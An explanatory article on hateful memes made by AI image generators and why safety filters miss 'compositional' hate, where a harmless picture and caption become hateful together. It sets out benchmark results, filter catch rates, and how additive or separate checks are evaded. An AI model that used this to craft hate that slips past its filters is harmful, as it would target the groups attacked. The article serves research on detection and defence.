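# Hateful memes made by multimodal AI models, and why safety filters miss them

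## Memes, hate, and the models that make and check them

An internet meme is a picture, usually with a short caption, that people copy, vary and share online. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for any idea or habit that spreads by imitation. The same photograph or cartoon figure may appear with thousands of different captions, and regular readers know from the picture alone roughly what kind of joke to expect. A hateful meme uses this form to attack or demean people because of their race, religion, sex, disability or a similar trait.

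AI models can now write the caption, draw the picture, or produce the finished meme from a single instruction. The companies that run these models use other models to catch hateful requests and results, and social platforms use models to catch hateful posts. Some hateful content still gets through. One reason is compositional hate, in which a photograph and a sentence that are each harmless alone become hateful together.

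### What makes a meme hateful

Platforms need a working definition of hate. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, covers "direct attacks against people – rather than concepts or institutions" on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. It therefore mostly allows users to mock a religion's doctrine, but not its believers. Meta sorts attacks into two tiers. The more severe tier includes comparisons of people to animals or microbes, claims that a group are violent criminals or sexual predators, Holocaust denial, and jokes about the victims of hate crimes. The other includes insults about character, intelligence or worth, and calls to exclude a group from politics, work or public places. Both tiers apply to attacks "in written or visual form",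 so a drawing with no words can break the rules.

What the policy counts as hate speech changes over time. An earlier version listed comparisons of women to household objects as dehumanising speech, but the current one does not. Annotators using the earlier version would readily have labelled a meme with such a comparison a violation, though under the current version that label is arguable. A detector (a model that labels finished content as hateful or not) trained on the older labels may therefore not match the current policy.

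Meta also allows some otherwise banned content as satire, provided it mocks the offending elements. A racist and someone making fun of racists might post the same cartoon, and the policy treats the two posts differently, so a moderator has to work out what each poster meant.

Hateful memes make that hard to do. Ma, Shen and colleagues, in *From Meme to Threat*, describe how humour makes a hateful ideology look more acceptable, and they point out that the characters in several notorious examples are grinning. Anyone who objects can be told that it was only a joke, and the picture, taken by itself, is consistent with that answer. (The point about humour comes from earlier work that they cite. They did not test how often readers or moderators accept the excuse.)

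Makers can also disguise hate with inside references, and many hateful memes rely on coded phrases or stock characters that only a certain crowd understands. Pepe the Frog is a cartoon character with many innocent uses and a number of racist ones, and an outsider who sees a new variant may see only a frog. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem with AI models. They asked seven freely available models 25 questions about each of 39 hateful memes, 34 of which came from the website of the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against hate. The models sometimes struggled with the less popular memes but could recognise and describe them once the question included the meme's name. They had the background knowledge, but the image alone had not been enough to prompt it. The sample is small and most of its memes are famous, so it probably understates the difficulty with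 obscure ones.

### Models that read pictures and models that draw them

A large multimodal model (LMM) takes in or produces more than one kind of data, here text and images. The models in that experiment are vision-language models (VLMs), a type that reads images and text and answers in text. A VLM's image encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers, and another part does the same for words. Training adjusts the two parts until a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" produce similar lists, and the model can then use both to write an answer. A VLM can explain a meme, suggest a caption for a photograph, or serve as a detector.

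An image generator works in the other direction, making or editing pictures from instructions. Until recently the dominant kind was the diffusion model, of which Stable Diffusion and the earlier DALL·E models are the best known. It starts with random noise and removes a little at a time over many steps, while an encoding of the user's text steers each step towards a matching picture. This works well for a prompt that lists objects and a style. But Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, found that diffusion models often fail on abstract or complicated prompts, returning smears, black patches or illegible lettering. Their poor lettering makes them less suited to captioned pictures such as memes.

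Newer generators build image-making into a language model. OpenAI released one in March 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the generator as part of GPT-4o, able to draw on everything that model has learned, transform pictures given as input, and reliably put text into images. Google's equivalents are called Nano Banana. According to Google's *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model*, Nano Banana 2 uses the general knowledge of Gemini, the company's main language model, together with pictures it finds on the web. These newer generators and diffusion models overlap, since a system can plan a picture with a language model and still produce it by removing noise. Users can now start from a loosely worded idea, whereas a diffusion model needed something closer to a list of visible things.

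Building the generator into a chatbot also lets the user ask for changes without starting again. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a safety document from April, describes a "thinking mode" that reasons about the request, searches the web and makes several images from one prompt. It can make up to eight, with the same characters and objects throughout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*; before that, users had to prompt for each image separately and stitch the set together by hand. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) presents the September release, which is better at keeping earlier changes in place through a long series of edits. In November, OpenAI added short animations, announced in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). A person who cannot draw can now make a recurring character or a whole comic strip in one conversation.

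As far as anyone can count, these conversational generators are what the public mostly uses in late 2026. OpenAI reported more than 3 billion images a week in September and 4 billion in November. Google's figures are patchier. Users of its Gemini app made a billion images with Nano Banana Pro in the two months after its launch in November 2025, when free accounts could make three a day with it, according to 9to5Google's *The Gemini app has generated 1 billion Nano Banana Pro images*. Nano Banana 2 then became the app's standard generator and was added to Google's search engine, according to Google's *Nano Banana 2*. The current version, 2.1, reached the image-editing app Google Pics in the week of 16 November, according to Gangwar (2026), *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*. None of these counts separates memes from other images or includes pictures that people make at home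 with a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion.

Researchers often prefer downloadable models because they can control the whole system and repeat a test exactly. Leng and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five openly available generators of the newer kind, none of which powers ChatGPT or Gemini. Findings from such models are good evidence about a type of design but weaker evidence about what a ChatGPT user would get, partly because a commercial service adds checks around its generator.

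### The path of a request

When someone uploads a photograph and asks a chatbot to turn it into a captioned cartoon, the request typically goes through four steps.

1. The service checks the prompt. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* explains, a language model compares the request with the company's rules before it goes to the generator. A second model then examines the text together with any uploaded pictures.
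2. The model may refuse on its own account. Its training has included examples of requests to turn down, and it can answer with an apology, or with an offer of something milder.
3. If neither of those stops the request, the generator makes the picture.
4. The service checks the output. At OpenAI the model that examined the uploaded pictures also inspects the finished image, and the user sees nothing if it finds a violation.

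Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Context-Aware Contrastive Learning Framework for Hateful Meme Detection and Segmentation*, sort safety measures into families that fit onto this path. They use "alignment" to mean extra training on safety data and human preferences, which produces the refusals in step 2. With inference guidance, the operator influences the same step without retraining, by giving the model standing instructions or adjusting its choice of words as it writes. Their input and output filters are steps 1 and 4, and "safety filter" here means only these checks, which sit outside the generator. Su and colleagues designed their own filter for confounder memes, which change from hateful to harmless, or back, when someone replaces only the picture or only the caption.

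Every edit in a conversation is a new request, so a cartoon that took five rounds to finish has gone through the path five times. Once the user posts it, a social platform may run its own detector, which typically has access to the finished picture and the accompanying post but not the conversation that produced the picture. For a person running a downloaded model at home, the path can consist of only steps 2 and 3.

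### Measuring a detector

Three measures recur in research on detectors. To define them, suppose a platform receives 10,000 memes in an hour, 100 of them hateful, and runs a detector on all of them.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless memes | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of hateful items that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hateful, here 80 of 278, or about 29%.

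So a detector with a respectable recall and a low FPR can still be wrong about seven flags in ten, simply because harmless memes are so much more common. If a fraction $p$ of all the memes is hateful, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall}\times p}{\text{recall}\times p + \text{FPR}\times(1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 1%, this gives the 29% precision above. On a test set in which half the memes are hateful, the same detector's precision is almost 98%. A platform can therefore learn very little from a precision figure from a research dataset without also knowing the share of hate in that dataset and in its own traffic. Plain accuracy, the share of all items that the detector labels correctly, can mislead even more. When 1% of memes are hateful, this detector's accuracy is 97.8%, while a detector that never flagged anything would score 99%.

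Companies' own figures do not always translate into recall and FPR. OpenAI tested the more precise of its two Images 2.5 models with prompts it wrote to draw out forbidden images. In the hate category, 87.7% of the prompts ended in a harmless image, 11.9% in a block, and 0.36% in a forbidden image that the user would have seen. The blocks and misses imply a recall of 97%, but that figure is uncertain because the blocks may include requests that the system stopped before making an image, some of which might have come out harmless. The labels are also automatic, and OpenAI warns that they may contain errors. A hateful meme that the grader overlooked would be counted in the 87.7%. The test has no FPR either, since every prompt was an attempt to get something forbidden.

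### Three separate questions

Whether models can make hateful memes, whether filters stop them, and whether the memes spread are separate questions, and evidence on one settles little about the others. Leng and colleagues switched off all external safety mechanisms before generating their 82,880 images, so their main results show what generators can produce, but not how much of it would get through a working service. OpenAI's test does run through the company's whole chain of checks, but only for its own products and on a fixed list of prompts. Neither involved posting anything. Measuring spread requires platform data on who shared a picture and how many people saw it, as well as evidence that an AI model made it. That evidence is needed because some hateful memes online predate these models, such as the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature by a human cartoonist that still turns up on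 4chan and Reddit.

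## Why checking picture and caption separately fails

### The Hateful Memes Challenge

The standard test of compositional hate is a dataset that Facebook, now Meta, released in May 2020. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) describe building it so that a model could do well only by reading the picture and caption together. Earlier tests meant to require both often didn't. On some sets of questions about photographs, for example, fairly simple models scored well without much understanding of the picture.

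"The Hateful Memes Challenge" uses examples that are unkind but not hateful, to avoid printing real hate speech. One puts the caption "love the way you smell today" on a picture of a skunk. The caption is pleasant and the picture is ordinary, but together they make an insult. Replacing the skunk with roses turns the meme into a compliment. Keeping the skunk but changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell" turns it into a plain statement about skunks. The two altered versions are confounder memes.

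To make the real dataset, Kiela and colleagues started with more than a million images from public American social media groups. Removing duplicates and images that were not memes left 162,000. Hired annotators then removed memes that were not in English, that broke other rules, such as those against nudity or calls to violence, or that contained slurs, which can be recognised without the picture. They looked for a stock photograph that would preserve the meaning of each of the roughly 46,000 remaining memes, then rebuilt the meme with that photograph or discarded it if they found none. A different set of annotators rated the results for hatefulness. Finally, annotators looked for the smallest change to the picture or caption that would make each hateful meme harmless. The finished dataset has 10,000 memes, each of which took an average of 27 minutes of annotators' time.

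Making confounders also showed whether a meme's hate came from the picture, the caption or the combination. If annotators could make the meme harmless by changing either part alone, the hate came from the combination. If no new caption could make it harmless, the picture was hateful by itself. When only one part was hateful, it was almost always the caption.

Of the 1,000 test memes, 500 are hateful. In 400 of these, the hate comes from the combination of picture and caption, while in the other 100 the picture or caption is hateful on its own. The 500 harmless memes consist of 400 confounders and 100 unrelated memes. A filter that flagged every meme with a hateful picture or caption, and no others, would catch 100 of the 500 hateful memes and raise no false alarms. Its recall would be 20% and its accuracy 60%. The actual results from 2020 are below, where guessing would score 50%.

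| Who or what judged the memes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained annotators | 84.7% |
| Best model reading picture and caption together | 69.5% |
| Average of separate picture and caption scores | 63.2% |
| Caption alone | 62.8% |
| Picture alone (better of two models) | 52.7% |

Averaging a picture score with the caption score gained 0.4 points over the caption score alone, which is less than the variation between training runs. The annotators' 15% error rate probably reflects disagreement about what counts as hate as much as careless reading, since raters agreed only moderately.

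More than 3,300 people entered the competition that followed. According to Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020), the best entry scored 0.845 on AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random hateful meme above a random harmless one. Kiela and colleagues' best model had scored 0.754 on the earlier test set. The winning score isn't comparable with the human 84.7%, which measures accuracy. The final test was also harder in one respect. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020), the organisers had added confounders chosen because one of the original models got them wrong.

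Confounders block some shortcuts. For example, "dishwasher" was among the ten most common words both in the compositional hateful memes and in the harmless ones made by changing the picture, so treating it as a warning sign helps a model little. But confounders can also create shortcuts. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) reports that annotators had made most of the hateful memes harmless with a caption that describes the picture, like the remark about skunks. A model might learn to treat descriptive captions as safe without using the picture.

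Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence that detectors learn habits of this sort. In *FBHM*, they made 5,000 memes from 500 originals, with ten versions of each that differ only in the group shown. Models that did well on the older datasets performed near-randomly on these. A good score on the 2020 memes is therefore weak evidence that a detector can relate pictures to captions in general.

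### Blocking a meme when either part looks bad

The simplest filter checks the picture and the caption separately and blocks the meme if either check fails. To catch the unkind skunk meme, it has to flag either the caption, which also blocks the compliment with the roses, or the picture, which also blocks the harmless remark about skunks. A filter that allows both harmless memes has to clear that caption and that picture, so it also allows the insult.

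Better checkers would not help, because these have already classified each part correctly. The same problem arises with any hateful meme whose picture and caption each also appear in a harmless meme. The filter either misses the hateful meme or wrongly flags a harmless one.

An operator might accept these false alarms, because few people would mind losing pictures of skunks. False alarms do more harm with real hateful memes. Many of these memes use just an ordinary photograph of someone from the group they attack, so a filter that flagged such photographs would remove pictures of the people it was meant to protect.

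"Picture" here means the picture without its words. A detector given the finished meme as one image may be able to read the caption printed on it, and so check both parts. In *Unpacking Hateful Memes*, a 2025 paper from researchers at Syracuse University and Amazon, a detector given only the image reached 75.1% accuracy on the Hateful Memes data, against 63.2% for one given only the text. The paper attributes the difference to the image detector's ability to read the caption.

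### Adding two separate scores

A filter can instead give the picture and the caption separate suspicion scores, add them, and block the meme if the total exceeds a threshold. Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020) calls this late fusion, because the system combines picture and caption only after scoring each one. Late fusion is easier to build than early fusion, in which a model processes both together before classifying the meme.

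Adding the picture and caption scores can handle the skunk example above. Suppose the skunk and "love the way you smell today" score 0.8 each, the roses and the remark about skunks score 0.2 each, and the threshold is 1.2. The insult totals 1.6, so the filter blocks it. The two harmless memes total 1.0 each and pass.

Separate scores for picture and caption are enough to classify a single meme and both its confounders correctly, so Kiela and colleagues go too far in arguing that this requires reasoning about picture and caption together. Finding scores that also work for pictures and captions the detector has never seen is much harder, as the 63.2% in the table suggests.

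In other cases, adding a score for the picture to a score for the caption cannot work. With the skunk, "you smell like this" is an insult and "you smell nothing like this" is a compliment, but with the roses the meanings are reversed.

| | "you smell like this" | "you smell nothing like this" |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk | unkind | kind |
| Roses | kind | unkind |

Call the scores $s$ for the skunk, $r$ for the roses, $a$ for "you smell like this" and $b$ for "you smell nothing like this", and let the threshold be $T$. To block both unkind memes, the filter needs

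$$s+a>T \quad\text{and}\quad r+b>T, \quad\text{so}\quad s+a+r+b>2T.$$

To let both kind memes through, it needs

$$s+b\le T \quad\text{and}\quad r+a\le T, \quad\text{so}\quad s+a+r+b\le 2T.$$

The same four numbers would have to add up to more than $2T$ and also to no more than $2T$, which is impossible for any choice of scores or threshold. Giving the picture more weight than the caption doesn't help, because it only changes the four numbers.

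Adding the picture and caption scores is not the only method that fails. The same problem affects any rule under which a more suspicious picture or caption never makes the whole meme less suspicious. If the skunk is at least as suspicious as the roses, then the skunk with "you smell nothing like this" must score at least as high as the roses with that caption. A filter that blocks the unkind roses version therefore also blocks the kind skunk version. If the roses are more suspicious, then with the other caption, blocking the unkind skunk version also blocks the kind roses version. A single scale from innocent to suspicious cannot describe these pictures, because the caption determines whether a picture of something smelly is kind or insulting.

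A detector that represents the relation between picture and caption doesn't have this problem. Suppose the skunk scores −1 and the roses +1 for pleasantness, while the caption scores +1 for "like this" and −1 for "nothing like this". Multiplying the picture's score by the caption's gives −1 for both unkind memes and +1 for both kind ones.

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, tested the general point on artificial data. They call a model additive if its score for a text $t$ and a picture $v$ splits into two separate pieces:

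$$f(t,v)=f_T(t)+f_V(v).$$

Researchers generated pairs of lists of numbers, with one list representing a picture and the other a text, and labelled each pair by whether the two lists pointed in broadly the same direction. An additive model reached 52.8% accuracy, close to guessing, while two models that could combine the lists in other ways reached 99.0% and 99.6%.

A model that can use the relation between text and picture may not do so. To check, Hessel and Lee take a trained model and compute its nearest additive version. They run the model on every text with every picture, including mismatched ones, and average the scores to find what each text and each picture contributes by itself. The additive version predicts from those contributions alone. On questions about photographs that researchers had balanced so that both inputs mattered, switching to the additive version cut one model's accuracy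 from 70.3% to 40.5%. But on seven ordinary tasks, mostly about social media posts, performance often fell little or not at all, even where a more elaborate model had beaten a simple one.

So the best joint model's 6-point lead over averaged scores on Hateful Memes does not by itself prove that the model was relating picture to caption. The dataset also cannot show how common the crossed skunk-and-roses pattern is among hateful memes. Its confounders are all harmless, so a hateful meme and its confounders never include the second hateful meme that the pattern requires. Separate scores must fail on this pattern, but the share of real hate that follows it is unknown.

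(One recent result makes addition look worse than it is. Guo, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *GatedCLIP*, averaged a standard model's numerical summaries of picture and caption, applied a simple additive classifier, and got an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. Kiela and colleagues' averaged scores had reached 0.65 on the corresponding validation memes, so the fault probably lies in that particular set-up.)

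### A definition for any number of parts

Compositional hate need not involve a caption, since two objects in one drawing can produce it too. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, give a definition that covers any number of parts. Let $V=\{v_1,\dots,v_n\}$ be a set of concepts, let $G(V)$ be the image that a generator makes from them, and let $F(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. The combination is a case of what they call multi-concept compositional unsafety when

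$$\bigl(\forall v_i\in V,\ F(v_i)=1\bigr)\ \land\ F(G(V))=0.$$

Generated content can be unsafe even when every concept in it is safe alone. For example, a syringe and white powder together suggest drug use. Compositional hate is the narrower case in which the combination is hateful. In a meme, the concepts can be the picture and the caption.

Zhang and colleagues also require the image to show all the concepts before they count such a case. If a generator leaves out the syringe, the image doesn't count, because it is harmless only through the generator's failure to follow the instruction. An image that is offensive for an unrelated reason doesn't count either. On this basis they built a benchmark of 51 concept pairs, 14 of them about hate speech and discrimination.

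$F$ is an ideal judge that always agrees with platform policy and human opinion. No such judge exists, and the whole difficulty is building one. A list of forbidden combinations would be a poor substitute, because a thousand harmless concepts make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, and because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a combination's meaning shifts with its social and cultural setting. The definition also covers both easy and hard cases. With "unkind" in place of "unsafe", it includes the skunk meme, which addition can catch, and the crossed memes, which addition cannot.

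### What a detector needs besides both parts

Giving a detector the picture and the caption together removes the logical obstacle. The detector still has to work out what the combination means.

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* argues that a hateful meme combines a presupposed context with a false claim. The presupposed context is a judgement about who is good and who is bad that the meme takes for granted. This idea comes from the philosopher Marques, who holds that hate speech not only vents an emotion but also presents hostility towards a group as the fitting response. The false claim arises either because the caption misdescribes the picture or because the two together promote a stereotype.

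The main example is a photograph of a white police officer shaking hands with a Black child, with a caption that praises the officer for "capturing them young". To see the hate, a reader has to connect "them" to the child and notice that the photograph shows a friendly handshake, not a capture. The reader must also know the stereotype that Black people are criminals, which neither the photograph nor the caption states. The caption would lose much of its force if the child were white.

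According to the paper, neither element alone makes a meme hateful. A joke that a volcano is handing out baked potatoes makes a false claim but isn't directed against anyone. With a different picture, the police caption can read as approval of policing young offenders, which the paper treats as a legitimate opinion. The second example is debatable because "them" may still refer to a whole group.

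The account is useful as a list of what to look for, but hate does not seem to require false claims. Kiela and colleagues sorted the attacks in the memes in their development set by type. Comparisons with criminals (17.2%) and negative stereotypes (15.6%) fit the account well, but mockery of hate crimes (14.0%), violent speech (9.6%) and calls for exclusion (4.0%) fit it less well. A demand to keep a group out is neither true nor false, and a joke about a massacre can be factually accurate. Stretching "misleading" to cover these too would mean that the second ingredient added little to the first.

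The accuracy of the paper's own detector is not much evidence for the theory, because its language model may have picked up all sorts of cues during training. The detector with components for both ingredients reached 80.1% accuracy on the paper's split of the Hateful Memes data. A version with only a language model, trained on the memes and prompted to look for false claims, reached 79.3%, and adding the component for presupposed context raised that by less than 0.2 points.

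Even models that receive the picture and text together often mislabel pairs that are harmful only in combination. For *VLSU*, a study from Apple, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) collected 8,187 pairs of photographs and texts covering 15 kinds of harm, including hate speech. One pair combines a rooftop with a remark about wondering what falling feels like. Models labelled about 90% of pairs correctly when the picture, text and combination were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when two safe parts made an unsafe whole. Because there were three labels, some of these errors may be unsafe pairs that a model called "borderline", which a cautious platform might still send to a person. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had judged both parts correctly. Instructing models to assess the picture, then the text, then the two together helped some weaker models but made almost no difference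 to the stronger ones.

VLMs can usually identify the dangerous detail in an image even when they misjudge the image as safe, at least for everyday dangers. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) made 60 pairs of images that differ in one small region, such as a traffic light that is red in one version or a detergent pod on a child's saucer. They asked three VLMs whether the request and the image were safe together and, separately, whether the crucial detail was there. The models wrongly passed unsafe images 78 times, and in 61 of those cases they answered the question about the detail correctly. The researchers traced the models' internal calculations and found that information about the hazard was lost between the image and the text after it. Strengthening that link recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards. None of the images concerned hate,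 where a detector also needs to know about stereotypes and past events.

Newer models still miss many harmful combinations. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested models on individually harmless images joined into one input. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 71.4% of the unsafe sets, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 64.1% and GPT-5.4 flagged 58.5%.

The most detailed study of models' reasons for labelling memes as hateful or not, *Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), used older and smaller systems. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, labelled 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset and explained each answer. All four failed to flag a meme that mocked a child with cancer. They recognised that it was a joke but missed whom it was about. They may still have had the background knowledge, as Ma and colleagues' models did with less popular memes. A correct label does not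 guarantee understanding either. GPT-4o mini flagged one racist meme, but its explanation blamed a neutral stock phrase in the caption and ignored the insulting words.

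## Why more capable image generators produce more hateful pictures

Within a few years, image generators have become much better at relating the parts of a request to each other. A model that can put the right two people in the right setting, doing what the user asked for, can also draw a combination that demeans someone. Most tests count hate together with nudity, gore and other unwanted content, so it is harder to say how much this improvement raises the risk of hateful images in particular.

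### The first measurements

The standard early study is *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), which its first author summarises in *On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes From Text-To-Image Models* (Qu, 2023). The team gave four models, including Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, three sets of harmful prompts and one set of captions for ordinary photographs. The harmful prompts came from the message board 4chan and from Lexica, a website where people share generated images along with their prompts. A classifier then sorted the 17,000 images into safe ones and those that were sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful or political.

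The classifier labelled 14.56% of all the images unsafe. The share was lowest for DALL·E 2, at 7.16%, and highest for Stable Diffusion, at 18.92%. It ranged from 15.83% to 50.56% on harmful prompts and was 0.5% on the ordinary captions, so the overall average depends heavily on the mix of prompts.

A second experiment tested whether Stable Diffusion could make hateful memes that merge a known character, such as Pepe the Frog, with the target of an attack. People often make these memes in a photo editor. The team took real examples, generated prompts that described how each target appeared, and ran the prompts with three image-editing methods. The best method, DreamBooth, produced pictures that were usable for a direct attack 24% of the time, and their quality was comparable to that of the handmade memes. Because the user supplied the hateful symbol, the test measured how well the model could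 copy and adapt existing hateful imagery.

Newer models have replaced all four, and the percentages are no guide to what current generators do.

### Harmless concepts, unsafe pictures

Zhang and colleagues tested compositional cases with a benchmark called TwoHamsters, so named because hamsters are solitary and fight when two share a cage. It turns 51 concept pairs, 14 of them about hate, into about 20,000 prompts. Some 5,900 prompts ask for both concepts of a pair in one scene, and another 11,700 ask for one concept alone, to check that a model can draw it. The team tested ten models that accept only text and three that also accept pictures.

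A picture that leaves out one of the two concepts is no evidence of caution. To separate clumsiness from safety, let $a$ be the share of images that show both concepts, and $h$ the share that show both and are also unsafe. Zhang and colleagues use two measures:

$$\text{defence rate}=1-h,\qquad \text{conditional defence rate}=1-\frac{h}{a}.$$

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a defence rate of 58.54%, mostly because it often failed to draw both concepts. Only 48.59% of its images showed both, and 41.46% of all its images were unsafe combinations. About 85% of the images that showed both concepts were therefore unsafe, which leaves a conditional defence rate of 14.67%.

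| Generator | Showed both concepts | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.59% | 58.54% | 14.67% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 76.78% | 28.45% | 6.81% |
| Janus Pro | 74.00% | 30.83% | 6.52% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.43% | 9.45% | 3.09% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.35% | 1.57% | 0.93% |
| GPT-image-2 (510 prompts) | 87.75% | 15.95% | 4.22% |

The defence rate fell mostly because newer models no longer leave out parts of the request. The smaller fall in the conditional rate may have a similar cause, since a weak model can draw both objects without putting them in the relation that makes the scene offensive. GPT-image-2, a commercial OpenAI model that the team accessed through the company's API, did little better than the open models. It improved when the request included images, with a conditional defence rate of 22.76% when it had to merge two harmless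 images and 26.90% when it had to add one concept to an image of the other. About three in four of the combinations it drew in these tests were still unsafe.

FLUX.1's figures partly reflect how the team chose the prompts. They kept a prompt only if FLUX.1's own picture for it matched the intended concepts and passed human checks, so a high score for that model was almost certain. But the trend does not depend on FLUX.1. The team did not use Stable Diffusion 3.5 or CogView4, another recent model, to select prompts, and both still had defence rates below 10%.

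The automatic judge is a bigger worry. Zhang and colleagues trained it on TwoHamsters, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.83 on that benchmark but only 0.49 on a different set of combinations. If the judge has learned which pairs count as unsafe, it may mark an image as unsafe whenever it recognises both objects, even if their arrangement is harmless. That would push every conditional defence rate towards zero.

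The benchmark also uses "unsafe" broadly. Its pairs include a sandstorm with a city and a meteor with the Earth, both filed under societal harm, though few people would want a generator to refuse either. The 1.57% therefore does not measure hate specifically. However, Zhang and colleagues report that hate and harassment were among the hardest categories to defend against, because no single object identifies them.

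### What defences did against the same pairs

The team then tested existing safety filters on unsafe combinations generated by FLUX.1. Stable Diffusion's own filter caught none of them, and a detector for nudity and similar content caught 0.6%. The classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion* caught 21%, and LLaVA-Guard, a VLM trained for safety checks, caught 47%. The best single filter, which checks only the prompt, caught 83%. Combining it with an image filter raised this to 92%.

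That last figure comes with many false alarms. The published accuracy, recall and precision imply that the combined filter wrongly flagged roughly 35% of the harmless items. If 1% of real requests were unsafe, fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct. Nearly all the false alarms come from the prompt filter, which by itself wrongly flagged about the same share of harmless items.

Extra training helped the detectors, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues retrained two image detectors on half of the TwoHamsters samples and tested them on the other half, where the same pairs appeared in new prompts. Recall rose from 21.46% to 90.56% for the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier and from 24.74% to 84.87% for a second detector, PerspectiveVision. When the test contained only unseen pairs, recall was 68.26% and 69.89%, respectively. Both figures are far above the starting values, so the detectors had learned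 something general, but part of the gain came from memorizing particular pairs. The first detector also became more prone to false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 57.65% on unseen pairs, which implies that about half of its flags were wrong.

Concept erasure edits or retrains the generator so that it can no longer draw a chosen thing, which suits a hate symbol better than a pair of everyday objects. Zhang and colleagues tested seven erasure methods and two methods based on added instructions on Stable Diffusion XL, using the ten pairs with the most prompts. The best erasure method raised the defence rate from 22.75% to 44.62%, but the share of images that showed both concepts fell by about 20 percentage points, almost as much as the defence rate rose. The conditional rate rose only from 6.22% to 13.13%, so most of the apparent safety came from damage to the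 model's ability to draw. The share of unrelated concepts that the model drew successfully also fell, from 88.52% to 71.41%.

The team tested erasure only on the pairs it was meant to remove. An operator would have to repeat the work for each new pair, and the model would lose more of its drawing ability each time.

### Diffusion models against language-model-based generators

Leng and colleagues asked whether image generators are riskier when they are built into language models. They compared two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, with five language-model-based generators: Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. Most of their 1,184 prompts came from *Unsafe Diffusion*. Each model generated ten images per prompt with external filters off. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier, then checked each image. A model's unsafe score for a prompt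 is the share of its ten images that the classifier labelled unsafe.

The gap was especially clear on long, descriptive prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large averaged 0.280 and Turbo averaged 0.200. Janus Pro averaged 0.613, and TokenFlow, the lowest of the five newer generators, averaged 0.300. These averages are based on only 30 prompts, which the team made by expanding 30 short ones.

The scores also depend on which classifier does the labelling. Leng and colleagues repeated the scoring with the classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*, which had agreed with human labels on 73.5% of a sample of 400 images, compared with 89.2% for OpenAI's. They read the second set of scores as confirming the first, but it doesn't for Janus, which scored 0.313 on the long prompts, below both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (0.383) and Turbo (0.337). On those prompts, FLUX.1-schnell, another diffusion model, scored 0.350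 and ranked above at least one language-model-based generator with either classifier. Janus Pro was the worst with both classifiers. The study is better evidence about particular models than about the two types of generator.

Leng and colleagues attribute the gap to the diffusion models, which often failed to interpret the prompt correctly. To check, they took 50 prompts from 4chan with complicated wording and wrote a harmless version of each. The shares of damaged images were as follows.

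| Generator | Damaged, harmless versions | Damaged, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 75.5% | 80.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Janus | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| TokenFlow | 4.5% | 0% |
| Bagel | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Janus Pro, VILA-U | 0% | 0% |

The classifier labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. Harmless prompts produced damaged images at a very similar rate, so the damage can't be a safety reaction to offensive words.

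When the long prompts were translated into Chinese, both diffusion models scored zero because their pictures were damaged or unrelated to the request. Illegible Chinese lettering can make a generator look safe in the same way. The newer generators, Janus and VILA-U, scored 0.183 and 0.243. The language probably hampered them too, since VILA-U had scored 0.460 in English even with a filter removing some of its output.

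### How much of the gap is understanding?

Damaged images lower the diffusion models' scores, but Leng and colleagues do not report how often the *undamaged* images were unsafe, which would be the counterpart of the conditional defence rate. A rough estimate is possible from a run in which they added an external filter. On the 4chan prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.027, while the five newer generators scored between 0.100 and 0.369. If 80% of its images were damaged and counted as safe, then its score on intact images was about

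$$\frac{0.027}{1-0.80}\approx 0.135,$$

which is within the newer generators' range. The same correction lifts Turbo only from 0.014 to about 0.04. So poor comprehension could account for most of the gap for one diffusion model and much less of it for the other. (Both corrections are probably too large, because the team picked the 50 prompts for their complicated wording and damage may have been rarer across all 500.)

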